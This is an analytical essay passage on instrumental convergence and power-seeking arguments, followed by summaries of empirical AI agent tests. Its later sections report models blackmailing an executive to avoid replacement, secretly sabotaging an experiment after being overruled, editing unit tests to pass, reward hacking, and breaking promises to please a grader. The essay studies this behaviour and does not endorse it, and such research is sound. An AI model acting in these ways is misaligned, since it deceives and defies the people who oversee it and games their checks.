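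Most real choices open some options and close others. In the original example, the hall offers three jobs but no shutdown, so it doesn't include everything the corridor offers. Tarsney also considers inclusion after relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues do, but this guarantees only that a random agent is *at least as likely* to take the more powerful option, because the extra lotteries may be useless. In his example, one path gives outcomes $A$, $B$ and $C$ with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers $A$ to $B$ takes the first path, and one that prefers $B$ to $A$ takes the second. These preferences are equally likely, so a random agent is no more likely to take the second path, despite the extra choice.

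Some options cannot be ranked by power at all in a way that predicts a random agent's choice. Suppose the robot's supervisor offers it two kinds of influence over its four possible outcomes. It can strike out one outcome and get an equal chance of each of the others. Or it can favour one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2 while the others have 1/6 each. The robot's expected utility depends on how many of the outcomes it likes:

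| Utilities | Strike one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A robot that likes every outcome but one wants to avoid that one, while a robot that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. An observer who has no idea which outcomes the robot likes may therefore still need to know how many it likes. Tarsney shows that distributions close to either row can meet all three of his conditions. So no ranking by power that covers every pair of options can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

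The ranking problem matters less when an agent can get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose the robot can either favour one outcome or try to take complete control, which carries some risk of ending up with an outcome worth 0. The hard-to-please robot will try if the risk is below 1/2, and the easy-to-please one will try if it is below 1/6. If the risk is below 1/6, an observer who doesn't know which kind of robot it is can still predict that it will try. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can do make only small changes in expected utility.

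An agent that already expects a very good outcome has little reason to take such a risk. The easy-to-please robot wouldn't accept any risk if it could eliminate the bad outcome instead. Tarsney also expects convergence to be much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't get near absolute power and pursuing power requires sacrifices. An agent can also gain power without others losing any. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the order.

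### Whole plans and first steps

Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but he finds less convergence than Bostrom did. He calls his agent Sia and draws the value she places on each possible world independently from a distribution that is symmetric about its mean. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two plans with different expected consequences. But she is more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance, steps that allow more choices later, and, in many cases, steps that preserve her present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

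The bias against chance arises because a plan that might lead to any of several worlds has an expected value averaged over all of them. Such a plan is rarely the best or the worst, while a plan that is certain to lead to one world more often is.

Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that a bias towards later choices isn't a bias towards survival. At each stage, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. She has only one plan in which she takes the safe option immediately, but many in which she starts by playing. If she is equally likely to settle on any plan, she will probably play. The example assumes that she might value each number of rounds survived in itself. If she cared only about what she could do after the game, she would have no reason to play.

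A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that more control over the future would help with the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would start by gaining resources or improving their technology. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases in such a case. More plans begin with a step that gains power, which favours that step, but those plans may leave more to chance, which counts against it. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

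The commenter answered that comparing whole plans differs from comparing first steps. Suppose Sia can either make a million small changes to the world, or spend one step improving her technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. She may be equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans, even though nearly all the plans that could be best for her begin with improving her technology. Likewise, the robot choosing between two doors is as likely to prefer shutdown to the hospital as the reverse, but three of its four plans go through the second door.

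The commenter suggested removing the uncertainty and keeping the number of available actions fixed, so that neither bias applied. Improving technology would still let Sia change the world more. The commenter is right on the narrower question of what Gallow's result implies, because an even chance between any two plans doesn't imply an even chance between first steps. It is unclear how often real decisions have the structure the commenter describes.

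Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, because an agent with new desires may later choose something its present desires rank lower. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Dreamland and relabelled rewards

Thorstad's first main objection to counting is a case he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which an agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of everything outside it, and the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

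Suppose the cupboard in the two-door example leads instead to nine rooms where the robot can count sheep for ever. If the twelve outcomes have independent rewards, the best one lies beyond the hall only three times in twelve. If the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, developers could make AI systems safer just by adding harmless rooms. If it is a poor guide, because any sensible agent would value the nine rooms about equally, then the number of states was also a poor reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown.

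The second answer is more plausible. If all nine rooms have the same reward, there are only four independent rewards, and the figure is again three in four. Any forecast of this kind therefore depends on which differences between outcomes the agent cares about. Turner and Tadepalli partly address this in *Montezuma's Revenge* by attaching rewards to items such as keys and swords instead of to every possible screen.

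Tarsney's inclusion result offers another reply, since it doesn't depend on counting states. If an agent outside Dreamland can also count sheep whenever it likes, staying outside gives it every option that Dreamland does and more. A random agent is then more likely than not to stay outside, however many harmless rooms Dreamland has.

Thorstad also argues that relabelled rewards are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on a rearranged version of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A relabelling that swaps these values would make robbery more attractive, but that doesn't show that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of relabellings that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, if training has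 made an AI system prefer shutdown to harming people, the number of other preferences it could have had is no evidence that it will resist shutdown.

This is a strong objection to treating three in four as the probability that a particular trained system will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues offer their result as a guide for someone with no other information, and developers nearly always have some. It still matters how easily training could have produced different goals. Thorstad's upbringing made it unlikely that he would enjoy robbing people, but developers may not know whether a system's training has had a similar effect.

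Thorstad expects advanced systems to learn human values fairly well. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise an obvious harm when someone described it. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do while carrying out a task, because a system that can judge a plan correctly may still tend to choose a harmful one.

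Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are less optimistic. Their reasons to doubt that developers will succeed in aligning powerful AI with human values include convergence, likely conflicts between AI and human goals, and the uninspiring record of existing alignment techniques. Even if developers do somewhat better than chance at giving systems good goals, the remaining risk could be serious. Tarsney points out that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad would reply that a system also has to be willing to disempower humanity to get that power. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that it would be willing, since an agent can gain power in their sense to save whales or help people.

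## If most plans that succeed are dangerous, will an AI choose a dangerous one?

Turner and colleagues' theorem is about goals, but other writers on AI safety have looked at plans. They argue that some tasks are so hard that nearly every plan that could accomplish them would be deadly, whatever the goals of the system carrying it out.

Rob Bensinger set out this argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write in a formal language. All he knows about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain on a computer). He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

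Bensinger gives three reasons why most plans that succeed at a very hard task would be dangerous. Succeeding usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes threats. And people would be in the way, because their bodies, food and air are resources and because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are harmless, but he thinks the vast majority are not, so the danger is "in the task itself". Zack Davis makes the same point when he calls instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology", a remark Alex Turner quotes in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026).

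This argument depends largely on counting only the plans that succeed. Suppose one random plan in ten gathers resources on a large scale, and one in a million of those plans succeeds, compared with one in a billion of the others. Ten billion random plans would then include about 1,000 successful plans that gather resources and 9 that don't. About 99 in 100 successful plans would gather resources, although only one in ten of all plans does. Nobody can draw the real sample, so the true figures are unknown.

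Weighting plans by length could make dangerous ones an even larger share of the sample. Under the usual scheme, each extra binary digit in a plan's description halves its probability. A plan that needs 20 extra digits to specify what it must leave undamaged is about a million times less likely than the same plan without them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar point in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue. He argues that most plans that would cure cancer would also acquire resources in ways hostile to human values, because those values take a lot of information to specify. A system that only wrote plans for people to inspect would have the same problem, since the inspectors might have to reject an enormous number before they found a good one.

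A commenter on the dialogue replaced "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster" and "solve the Riemann hypothesis". The argument's structure stays the same, but its conclusion is plainly wrong for chess. Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. On this view, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, but probably couldn't start a billion-dollar company, which is hard and closely tied to the outside world. If so, difficulty alone doesn't make a plan dangerous, and the argument only works for hard tasks that also require a great deal of power over the physical world.

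### Drawing at random is a way of choosing

Turner accepts that the world limits what any planner can achieve. He imagines standing in the middle of a long hallway with a few minutes to spare. A one-way door at one end leads to bananas, and one at the other end leads to apples. He can get either fruit or stay where he is, but he can't get both fruits, whatever he wants and however he thinks. The hallway doesn't determine which option he chooses.

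To predict which plan an AI will choose, an observer needs what Turner calls a *plan-generating function*, which takes the possible plans and picks one. He uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system computes its next action, which includes the whole selection process. Bensinger's thought experiment contains such a function. It samples plans, weighted by length, discards those that fail and carries out what is left, much as the random robot picks any route it has the charge for. An AI with an aversion to lying would choose differently from this sampler, and so would an AI that hated people, even with the same list of successful plans.

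Turner also thinks Bensinger and Davis are wrong to call their claim instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals. Their claim is that most plans that achieve some hard goal involve dangerous behaviour, which Turner calls *success-conditioned convergence*. If everyone knows that a system's only goal is to cure cancer, a claim about most goals is irrelevant, but most of the plans that would cure cancer could still be dangerous. Turner holds that both claims depend on how the agent chooses. His theorem with Tadepalli, for instance, requires that the agent's choices respond to changes in its goal.

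How much the choice matters is a question of arithmetic. Suppose 90 of 100 successful plans are harmful. A process that gives every plan the same chance does harm 90 per cent of the time. Now let a process give each safe plan $w$ times the weight of each harmful one, and let $r$ be the number of harmful plans for every safe one. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{r}{r + w}.$$

Here $r$ is 9. With $w = 81$, the probability of harm is $9/90$, or 10 per cent. To keep it at 10 per cent, $w$ always has to be nine times $r$:

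| Harmful plans per safe plan | Harm if every plan is equally likely | Weight needed for 10% harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 99 | 99% | 891 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 8,991 |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | about 9 million |

Turner is right that the count alone doesn't give a forecast, but his definition of "psychology" makes this easy to establish. A commenter on his essay pointed out that the term means the prior probability of each policy, whatever produces it. Anything that makes safe plans more likely is then psychology by definition. Even a perfect outside monitor that blocked every unsafe action would count, although it has nothing to do with how the AI thinks. The useful question is how large $w$ will be in the systems that developers build.

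### What a safe plan costs

Before anyone carries out a plan, it has only some probability of success, $s(x)$. Turner thinks that people who locate the danger in the task are quietly assuming an AI that picks the feasible plan with the highest $s(x)$. He compares it with an AI that does the same but considers only safe plans. The difference between their chances of success is the *alignment tax*:

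$$\text{tax} = \max_{x \in F} s(x) - \max_{x \in F_{\text{safe}}} s(x).$$

If the best plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the best safe plan 60 per cent, the tax (the drop in success rate from choosing the safe plan) is 20 percentage points.

Turner considers three cases. When no safe plan can succeed, as in his example of torturing everyone forever, the tax is at its maximum and the danger comes from the task. When the tax is zero and safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from the way the AI chooses. In between, the world determines the size of the tax, and the AI's selection process determines whether it chooses a safe plan anyway. Suppose an AI values success at 1 and subtracts $k$ from the value of any plan that does harm. If the safe plan has a $0.6$ chance of success and the harmful one $0.8$, a tax of 20 points, the AI prefers the safe plan when $0.6 > 0.8 - k$, that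 is, when $k$ is above 0.2. It can therefore prefer the safe plan even if it cares less than half as much about people as about its task.

The tax and the share of harmful plans are separate facts about a task, and they matter to different kinds of chooser:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Best harmful plan succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Best safe plan succeeds | 81% | 60% |
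| Alignment tax | none | 20 points |
| Harm from a uniform random chooser | 90% | 10% |
| Harm from an AI that maximises success | none | certain |

Bensinger's thought experiment is about the share of successful plans that are dangerous, but an AI that optimises for success would respond to how much avoiding dangerous plans lowers its chance of success. His second reason connects the two, because if taking resources and removing rivals makes plans more likely to work, avoiding dangerous plans probably does lower that chance.

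In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith hopes for AI systems that choose a safe plan even when a dangerous one would work better. He wants developers to focus on giving AI motives to reject "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than on giving it exactly the right long-term goals. He doesn't think these motives have to resemble human ones, provided they lead to safe behaviour whenever a dangerous option is actually available. He acknowledges a long-standing worry, about the *nearest unblocked strategy*, that an AI with some long-term aim may find a plan that its motives allow but that is very close to a forbidden one.

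Even an accurate check can pass mostly harmful plans if they far outnumber safe ones. Suppose a check passes every safe plan and one in 1,000 harmful plans, which gives each safe plan 1,000 times the weight of a harmful one. The check is given successful plans chosen at random. If there are 9 harmful plans for each safe one, fewer than 1 per cent of the plans that pass will be harmful. If there are a million, 99.9 per cent will be. The proportion could be higher still if the AI searches for harmful plans that its check will miss.

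### Gas in two containers

A commenter on Turner's essay replied that counting possibilities can explain an outcome well even when the way one is chosen could, in principle, change that outcome. Suppose two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. When someone closes the door, each side has about half the particles. The natural explanation is that very few arrangements put more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side. This is a good explanation even though a device that tracked the particles and opened and shut the door at the right moments could let them through in only one direction.

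The explanation gets better as the number of particles grows. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, more than 55 of 100 particles will be on the left about 14 per cent of the time. With 10,000 particles, which is far fewer than a real container holds, the chance of more than 5,500 on the left is roughly one in $10^{23}$. A door that made each lopsided arrangement 81 times as likely as an even one would then make no visible difference.

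Turner answered that, even if most programs that produced whole-brain emulation would kill everyone, people could not blame the space of programs rather than the way they draw from it. The commenter thought the space was a fair first explanation, as it is for the gas, but took no firm position on whether AI resembles the gas. The commenter complained, and it seems fair, that Turner had shown only that an AI *could* favour safe plans, which is a weak reply to someone who thinks nearly all successful plans are deadly.

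Counting works for the gas because the ordinary ways of closing a door don't depend on where the particles are. Someone can slam it or ease it shut, now or in an hour, with the same result. Counting fails for surgery because surgeons choose their cuts with the patient's survival in mind, even though most sequences of cuts that would remove a tumour would also kill the patient. Whether the gas analogy applies to AI therefore depends on whether training produces systems that choose among successful plans without regard to harm.

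### How training picks among solutions

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of this reasoning. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X, "absent any strong reason" to expect a Y. The disagreement is about whether training provides such a reason.

Bensinger wrote that machine learning was on course to produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he conceded in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argued that people trust ambitious plans because human brains usually make them, but AI systems lack much of the machinery that human brains share. He added that training on human text doesn't guarantee a human-like mind, since a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without resembling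 them.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* gives a reason to doubt that an AI would choose a dangerous plan. Language models first learn to predict human writing, including realistic conversations and stories about people, and the company thinks this may explain why modern training tends to produce human-like AI. If so, a model asked to cure cancer would start from the sorts of plans that people write about curing cancer, and few of those involve killing everyone.

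A starting point like this matters only if later training preserves it. Reinforcement learning seems to preserve a good deal. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained small language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, rewarding only success. As the models improved at the new task, their performance on older ones hardly changed. Models that learned by copying supplied answers lost much more of their earlier ability for the same gains.

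To see why, the researchers built a task with many equally good solutions. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the one it sees is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network starts with a probability of 60 per cent on "4", 10 per cent on "8" and 30 per cent on odd digits. Choosing uniformly among the correct answers would give each of the five even digits a probability of 20 per cent. The correct solution closest to the starting network drops the odd digits and keeps "4" six times as likely as "8", so their probabilities become 86 and 14 per cent. Reinforcement learning tended towards solutions close to the starting network, because a model learns from its own attempts and so reinforces what it was already inclined to do.

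There is a formula for an idealised version of this process. Developers often reward success but penalise a model for moving away from its starting probabilities $\pi_0$, with a strength $\beta$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective, in which the probability of a plan $y$ with reward $R(y)$ is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

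If two plans earn the same reward, training doesn't change their relative odds. A model that starts out 81 times as likely to write a certain safe plan as a harmful one will still be 81 times as likely to write it after training.

Giving harmful plans a lower reward quickly shifts the odds towards safe ones. Multiplying the odds by 81 takes a reward difference of $\beta \ln 81$, or about $4.4\beta$, and multiplying them by 9 million takes about $16\beta$. So the weight a safe plan needs grows in proportion to the number of harmful plans, but the reward difference needed to produce that weight grows only with the logarithm of that number. This is encouraging if developers can recognise harm when they assign rewards. Bensinger doubts they can do this where it matters most, because they can't safely give a system real examples of killing people to train against and must use imperfect substitutes.

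Experience with neural networks gives another reason to be careful about what to count. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that such arguments assign equal probability to every possibility without justification. It adds that the same reasoning would predict overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Large networks usually do well on new examples, even though countless settings of their parameters would overfit.

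But perhaps people were counting the wrong things. According to the *volume hypothesis*, settings that work on new examples take up much more of the space of possible settings than those that don't, so even a random draw would probably find one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes an earlier test by Peleg and Hein, who drew settings at random until a network fitted all its training data. Their networks did worse on new data than normally trained ones. In the 2026 experiments, with three network designs and two datasets, the advantage of normal training generally shrank as training data increased. A count of networks may therefore be a fair guide to what training produces, even where a count of possible answers is a poor one. Developers train networks, which then write plans, so Bensinger's count of plans is at least one step removed from the process he wants to predict.

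Researchers could test the gas analogy more directly by giving a model tasks with a known mix of harmful and safe plans that all work equally well, estimating $w$ from its choices, and then adding harmful plans. If the model does harm 10 per cent of the time when $r$ is 9, then $w$ is 81. With $w$ fixed, the model should do harm 55 per cent of the time when $r$ is 99. A rate near 55 per cent would mean that counting plans predicts this model's behaviour well once $w$ is known. A rate that stayed near 10 per cent would mean that the model was responding to harm itself, as a surgeon does. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training for success weakens that response. But nobody can safely offer a model the superhuman plans that Bensinger has in mind, so the results would have to carry over from much easier tasks.

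### Optimising hard for success

Turner considers a weaker claim than Bensinger's to be a valid conjecture. Under this claim, optimising hard for success tends, by default, to produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because so many plans are unsafe. This claim is explicitly about the selection process.

The number of unsafe plans matters here, but less than it seems to. Suppose a plan's harmfulness is unrelated to its chance of success, and success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. If 90 of 100 plans are harmful, the plan most likely to succeed is harmful nine times in ten. On average, that plan succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the best safe one 91 per cent, a gap of 8 points. With a million plans, of which 999,000 are harmful, the best plan is harmful 999 times in 1,000, but the average gap is only a tenth of a point. An AI that cared only about success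 would then almost always choose a harmful plan, but even a slight aversion to harm would almost always be enough to make it choose a safe one. The gap is large only if there are very few safe plans or if, as Bensinger argues, harmful steps tend to help plans succeed.

With a large tax, hard optimisation can overcome a good starting point. Return to the model that starts out 81 times as likely to write the safe plan. Let the reward be each plan's success rate, 0.6 for the safe plan and 0.8 for the harmful one, and suppose the model can write only these two. By the formula above, the result depends on how weakly training holds the model to its starting probabilities:

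| $\beta$ | Boost to the odds of the harmful plan | Harm after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 times | 3% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 8% |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 40% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 times | 99.6% |

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar result for training without such a penalty. An honest approach to a task works 80 per cent of the time, and a "hack", which earns the reward without doing the task, always works. At each step, the push towards an approach is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose the model starts out honest 19 per cent of the time, hacks 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, which earns nothing. The average reward is 0.162, so the push towards honesty is $0.19 \times 0.638 = 0.121$ and the push towards hacking is $0.01 \times 0.838 = 0.008$, and the model learns to be honest first.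 Once it is honest 95 per cent of the time and hacks 5 per cent of the time, the average reward is 0.81. Honesty now earns slightly less than average, so it becomes less likely and hacking becomes more likely, and with enough training this model always ends up hacking.

In Geodesic's model, when the two approaches earn the same reward, the one that starts out more likely becomes even more likely. A safe start therefore gives an advantage that grows if the tax is zero and shrinks if it isn't. Geodesic warns that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way. *Physics of RL* uses another toy model to suggest that training on a variety of tasks can have a similar effect to more training. A general habit of thinking about how to earn reward can win out even if it starts out very unlikely, as long as it helps across enough tasks.

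Real training falls short of this kind of optimisation in at least two ways. First, a model can't learn from plans it never tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models never came across some of the hacks that would have earned reward in training, and so stay closer to their imitation of human text. It predicts that this imitation will have less influence as developers use more reinforcement learning. Second, as Turner and Tadepalli noted, a trained system may not pursue the reward it received in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that earned a reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

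Either gap could make a harmful plan more or less likely, since a model that misses the best plan may miss a harmful one or a safe one. The conjecture is most convincing where harmful plans earn noticeably more reward, the model is likely to find them, and the people who assign rewards can't tell that they are harmful. Those conditions already occur on a small scale. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned to exploit flaws in their tests while their ordinary scores held steady or improved. The conditions are much less certain to hold for the plans Bensinger describes, because a plan that would kill everyone can't earn reward in training before someone carries it out. A model would have to learn to cut corners on smaller tasks and then do the same on a far larger one.

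## What do tests of AI agents show about their options and their choices?

Researchers can give a model a chance to cheat on a programming task and count how often it does, though nobody can safely offer it a plan that would kill everyone. They can also rerun the same situation hundreds of times, which isn't possible with a commuter or a motorcycle thief. Some experiments change what a model can do, while others keep its options the same and change its training, its beliefs or what it has seen other agents do.

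### Programming tests that only a cheat can pass

Programmers check code with *unit tests*, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters these tests so that correct code fails. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of the tests requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions tell the model to give the task description priority over the tests and to leave the tests unchanged. Code can therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, perhaps with a special rule for 7, so a model's pass rate measures how often it cheats.

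Some of the tasks were short puzzles, and others were repairs to large software projects. When the tests contained one wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the repairs but only 2.9 per cent of the puzzles. It had a full set of tools for the repairs and none for the puzzles, so its options may explain part of the gap. In another version of the repairs, where the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 49 per cent.

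The models could normally read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. A model that can't see the tests is like the thief facing the safe, because code that would pass exists but the model doesn't know which wrong answer to give. So the low rate doesn't show that the models had become unwilling to cheat.

Letting models read the tests but not edit them blocked only one way of cheating. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in a wider range of ways, and they could still use methods such as writing special rules for the tested inputs. To predict how much blocking one method will reduce cheating, a developer needs to know which methods the model tends to use.

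Adding an option also greatly reduced cheating in some models. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repairs fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The models could already avoid cheating by continuing to submit honest code that failed, but the new option gave them a way to stop. The models may also have taken it as a sign that the developers would welcome a report, in which case it changed how the models chose as well as what they could do.

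Changing only the instructions could have an even larger effect. On the contradictory puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The models' tools were the same throughout.

These results support a forecast that GPT-5 will often cheat on a large repair if the tests are wrong and it has no way to stop. They don't show how often it cheats at ordinary work, which also depends on how often tests are wrong. The rates also don't apply to later models. In a 2026 experiment described below, one newer OpenAI model working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time on puzzles from the same collection.

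### Blackmail or replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company learns that it faces replacement and that an executive has an embarrassing secret. It also learns that the company's decision-makers are unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. Salib, a legal scholar, reports blackmail rates of 79 to 96 per cent for five of the models. The highest figure appeared in the headline of Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

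The researchers also varied the model's reasons for acting. Aengus Lynch, one of them, identified two factors that were each enough to produce harmful behaviour: a threat to replace the model or reduce its autonomy, and a conflict between its goal and the developers'. Some models leaked company secrets because of a goal conflict alone, without any threat. Lynch's account appears in the online discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, where one reply objects that the models misbehaved only when they had "absolutely no other options".

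By the definitions used so far, this objection is mistaken, because the model could do nothing and accept its replacement. Blackmail was close to the only way to avoid replacement, so the scenario tested how determined the models were to avoid it. The objection is stronger as a warning about forecasts. Lynch said he had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone, and ordinary offices seldom combine a threat, a secret and no one to appeal to.

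One of the researchers replied that the study was a step in a longer search for the most realistic settings in which models misbehave, and that it had at least shown that models would do serious harm without being told to. The study was also meant to persuade people. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who wanted results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. The scenario didn't have to be typical to serve either aim.

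Some critics thought the models had recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. A commenter who rewrote it to make it more realistic found that Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself, even in a version without the affair. That weakens the critics' explanation for this model, although it could still have recognised the rewritten scenario as fiction.

Later models provide the best evidence that the scenario did not force the choice. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 per cent of the time, but that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in this test. Anthropic had changed the models' training, but the options in the test were the same.

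A perfect score on a familiar test may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of resisting temptations like those in the test, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding reasoning about values to the examples reduced the rate to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved its behaviour in a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on invented temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

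Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tried newer models in new scenarios. In one, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment. The project leader has overruled it and restricted where it can post. It can run the experiment, refuse, block it openly or sabotage it in secret, so honest alternatives are easier to find than in the blackmail scenario. With 20 runs for each model, the results included:

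| Model | Interfered openly | Interfered secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |

The models had the same options, so these differences come mainly from how they choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicions made little visible difference.

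Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed the scenario largely by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might misbehave in a version they didn't try. The samples are also small. Eleven cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent, and zero cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate as high as 16 per cent.

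A model's behaviour can be hard to predict from a single run, even when the scenario stays the same. In another story, a founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5 to send investors a misleading figure. In one run, the model sent the figure and removed a payment to the founder from a spreadsheet, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In a second, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

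### The same choice at different stages of training

Comparing different models shows that they choose differently, but not why. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compared versions of o3 from four stages of a single training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what people want or what earns a high score from its *grader*, the program that scores its answers. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, since graders mostly reward what developers want.

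To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users', the researchers gave two copies of it false beliefs about those preferences. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, and either copy could easily write both. If both copies write in the style they were taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

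The researchers didn't simply state these preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They also found that teaching the model only about the grader's preferences was not enough, since the model might infer that users wanted the same thing, so they gave the grader and the users opposite preferences.

Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, though the size of the change varied between tasks. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties. If later versions had only been better at remembering the documents, their behaviour in those conflicts should have changed about as much.

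The researchers then made the choice a moral one. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each row, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wants the opposite of what the grader wants. For the early version, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise. For the late version it multiplies them by about 68:

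$$\frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91} \approx 68.$$

The late version is also more capable, so differences between rows could reflect ability as well as choice. Comparing the two copies within a row avoids this problem, because they come from the same version and have the same tools. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

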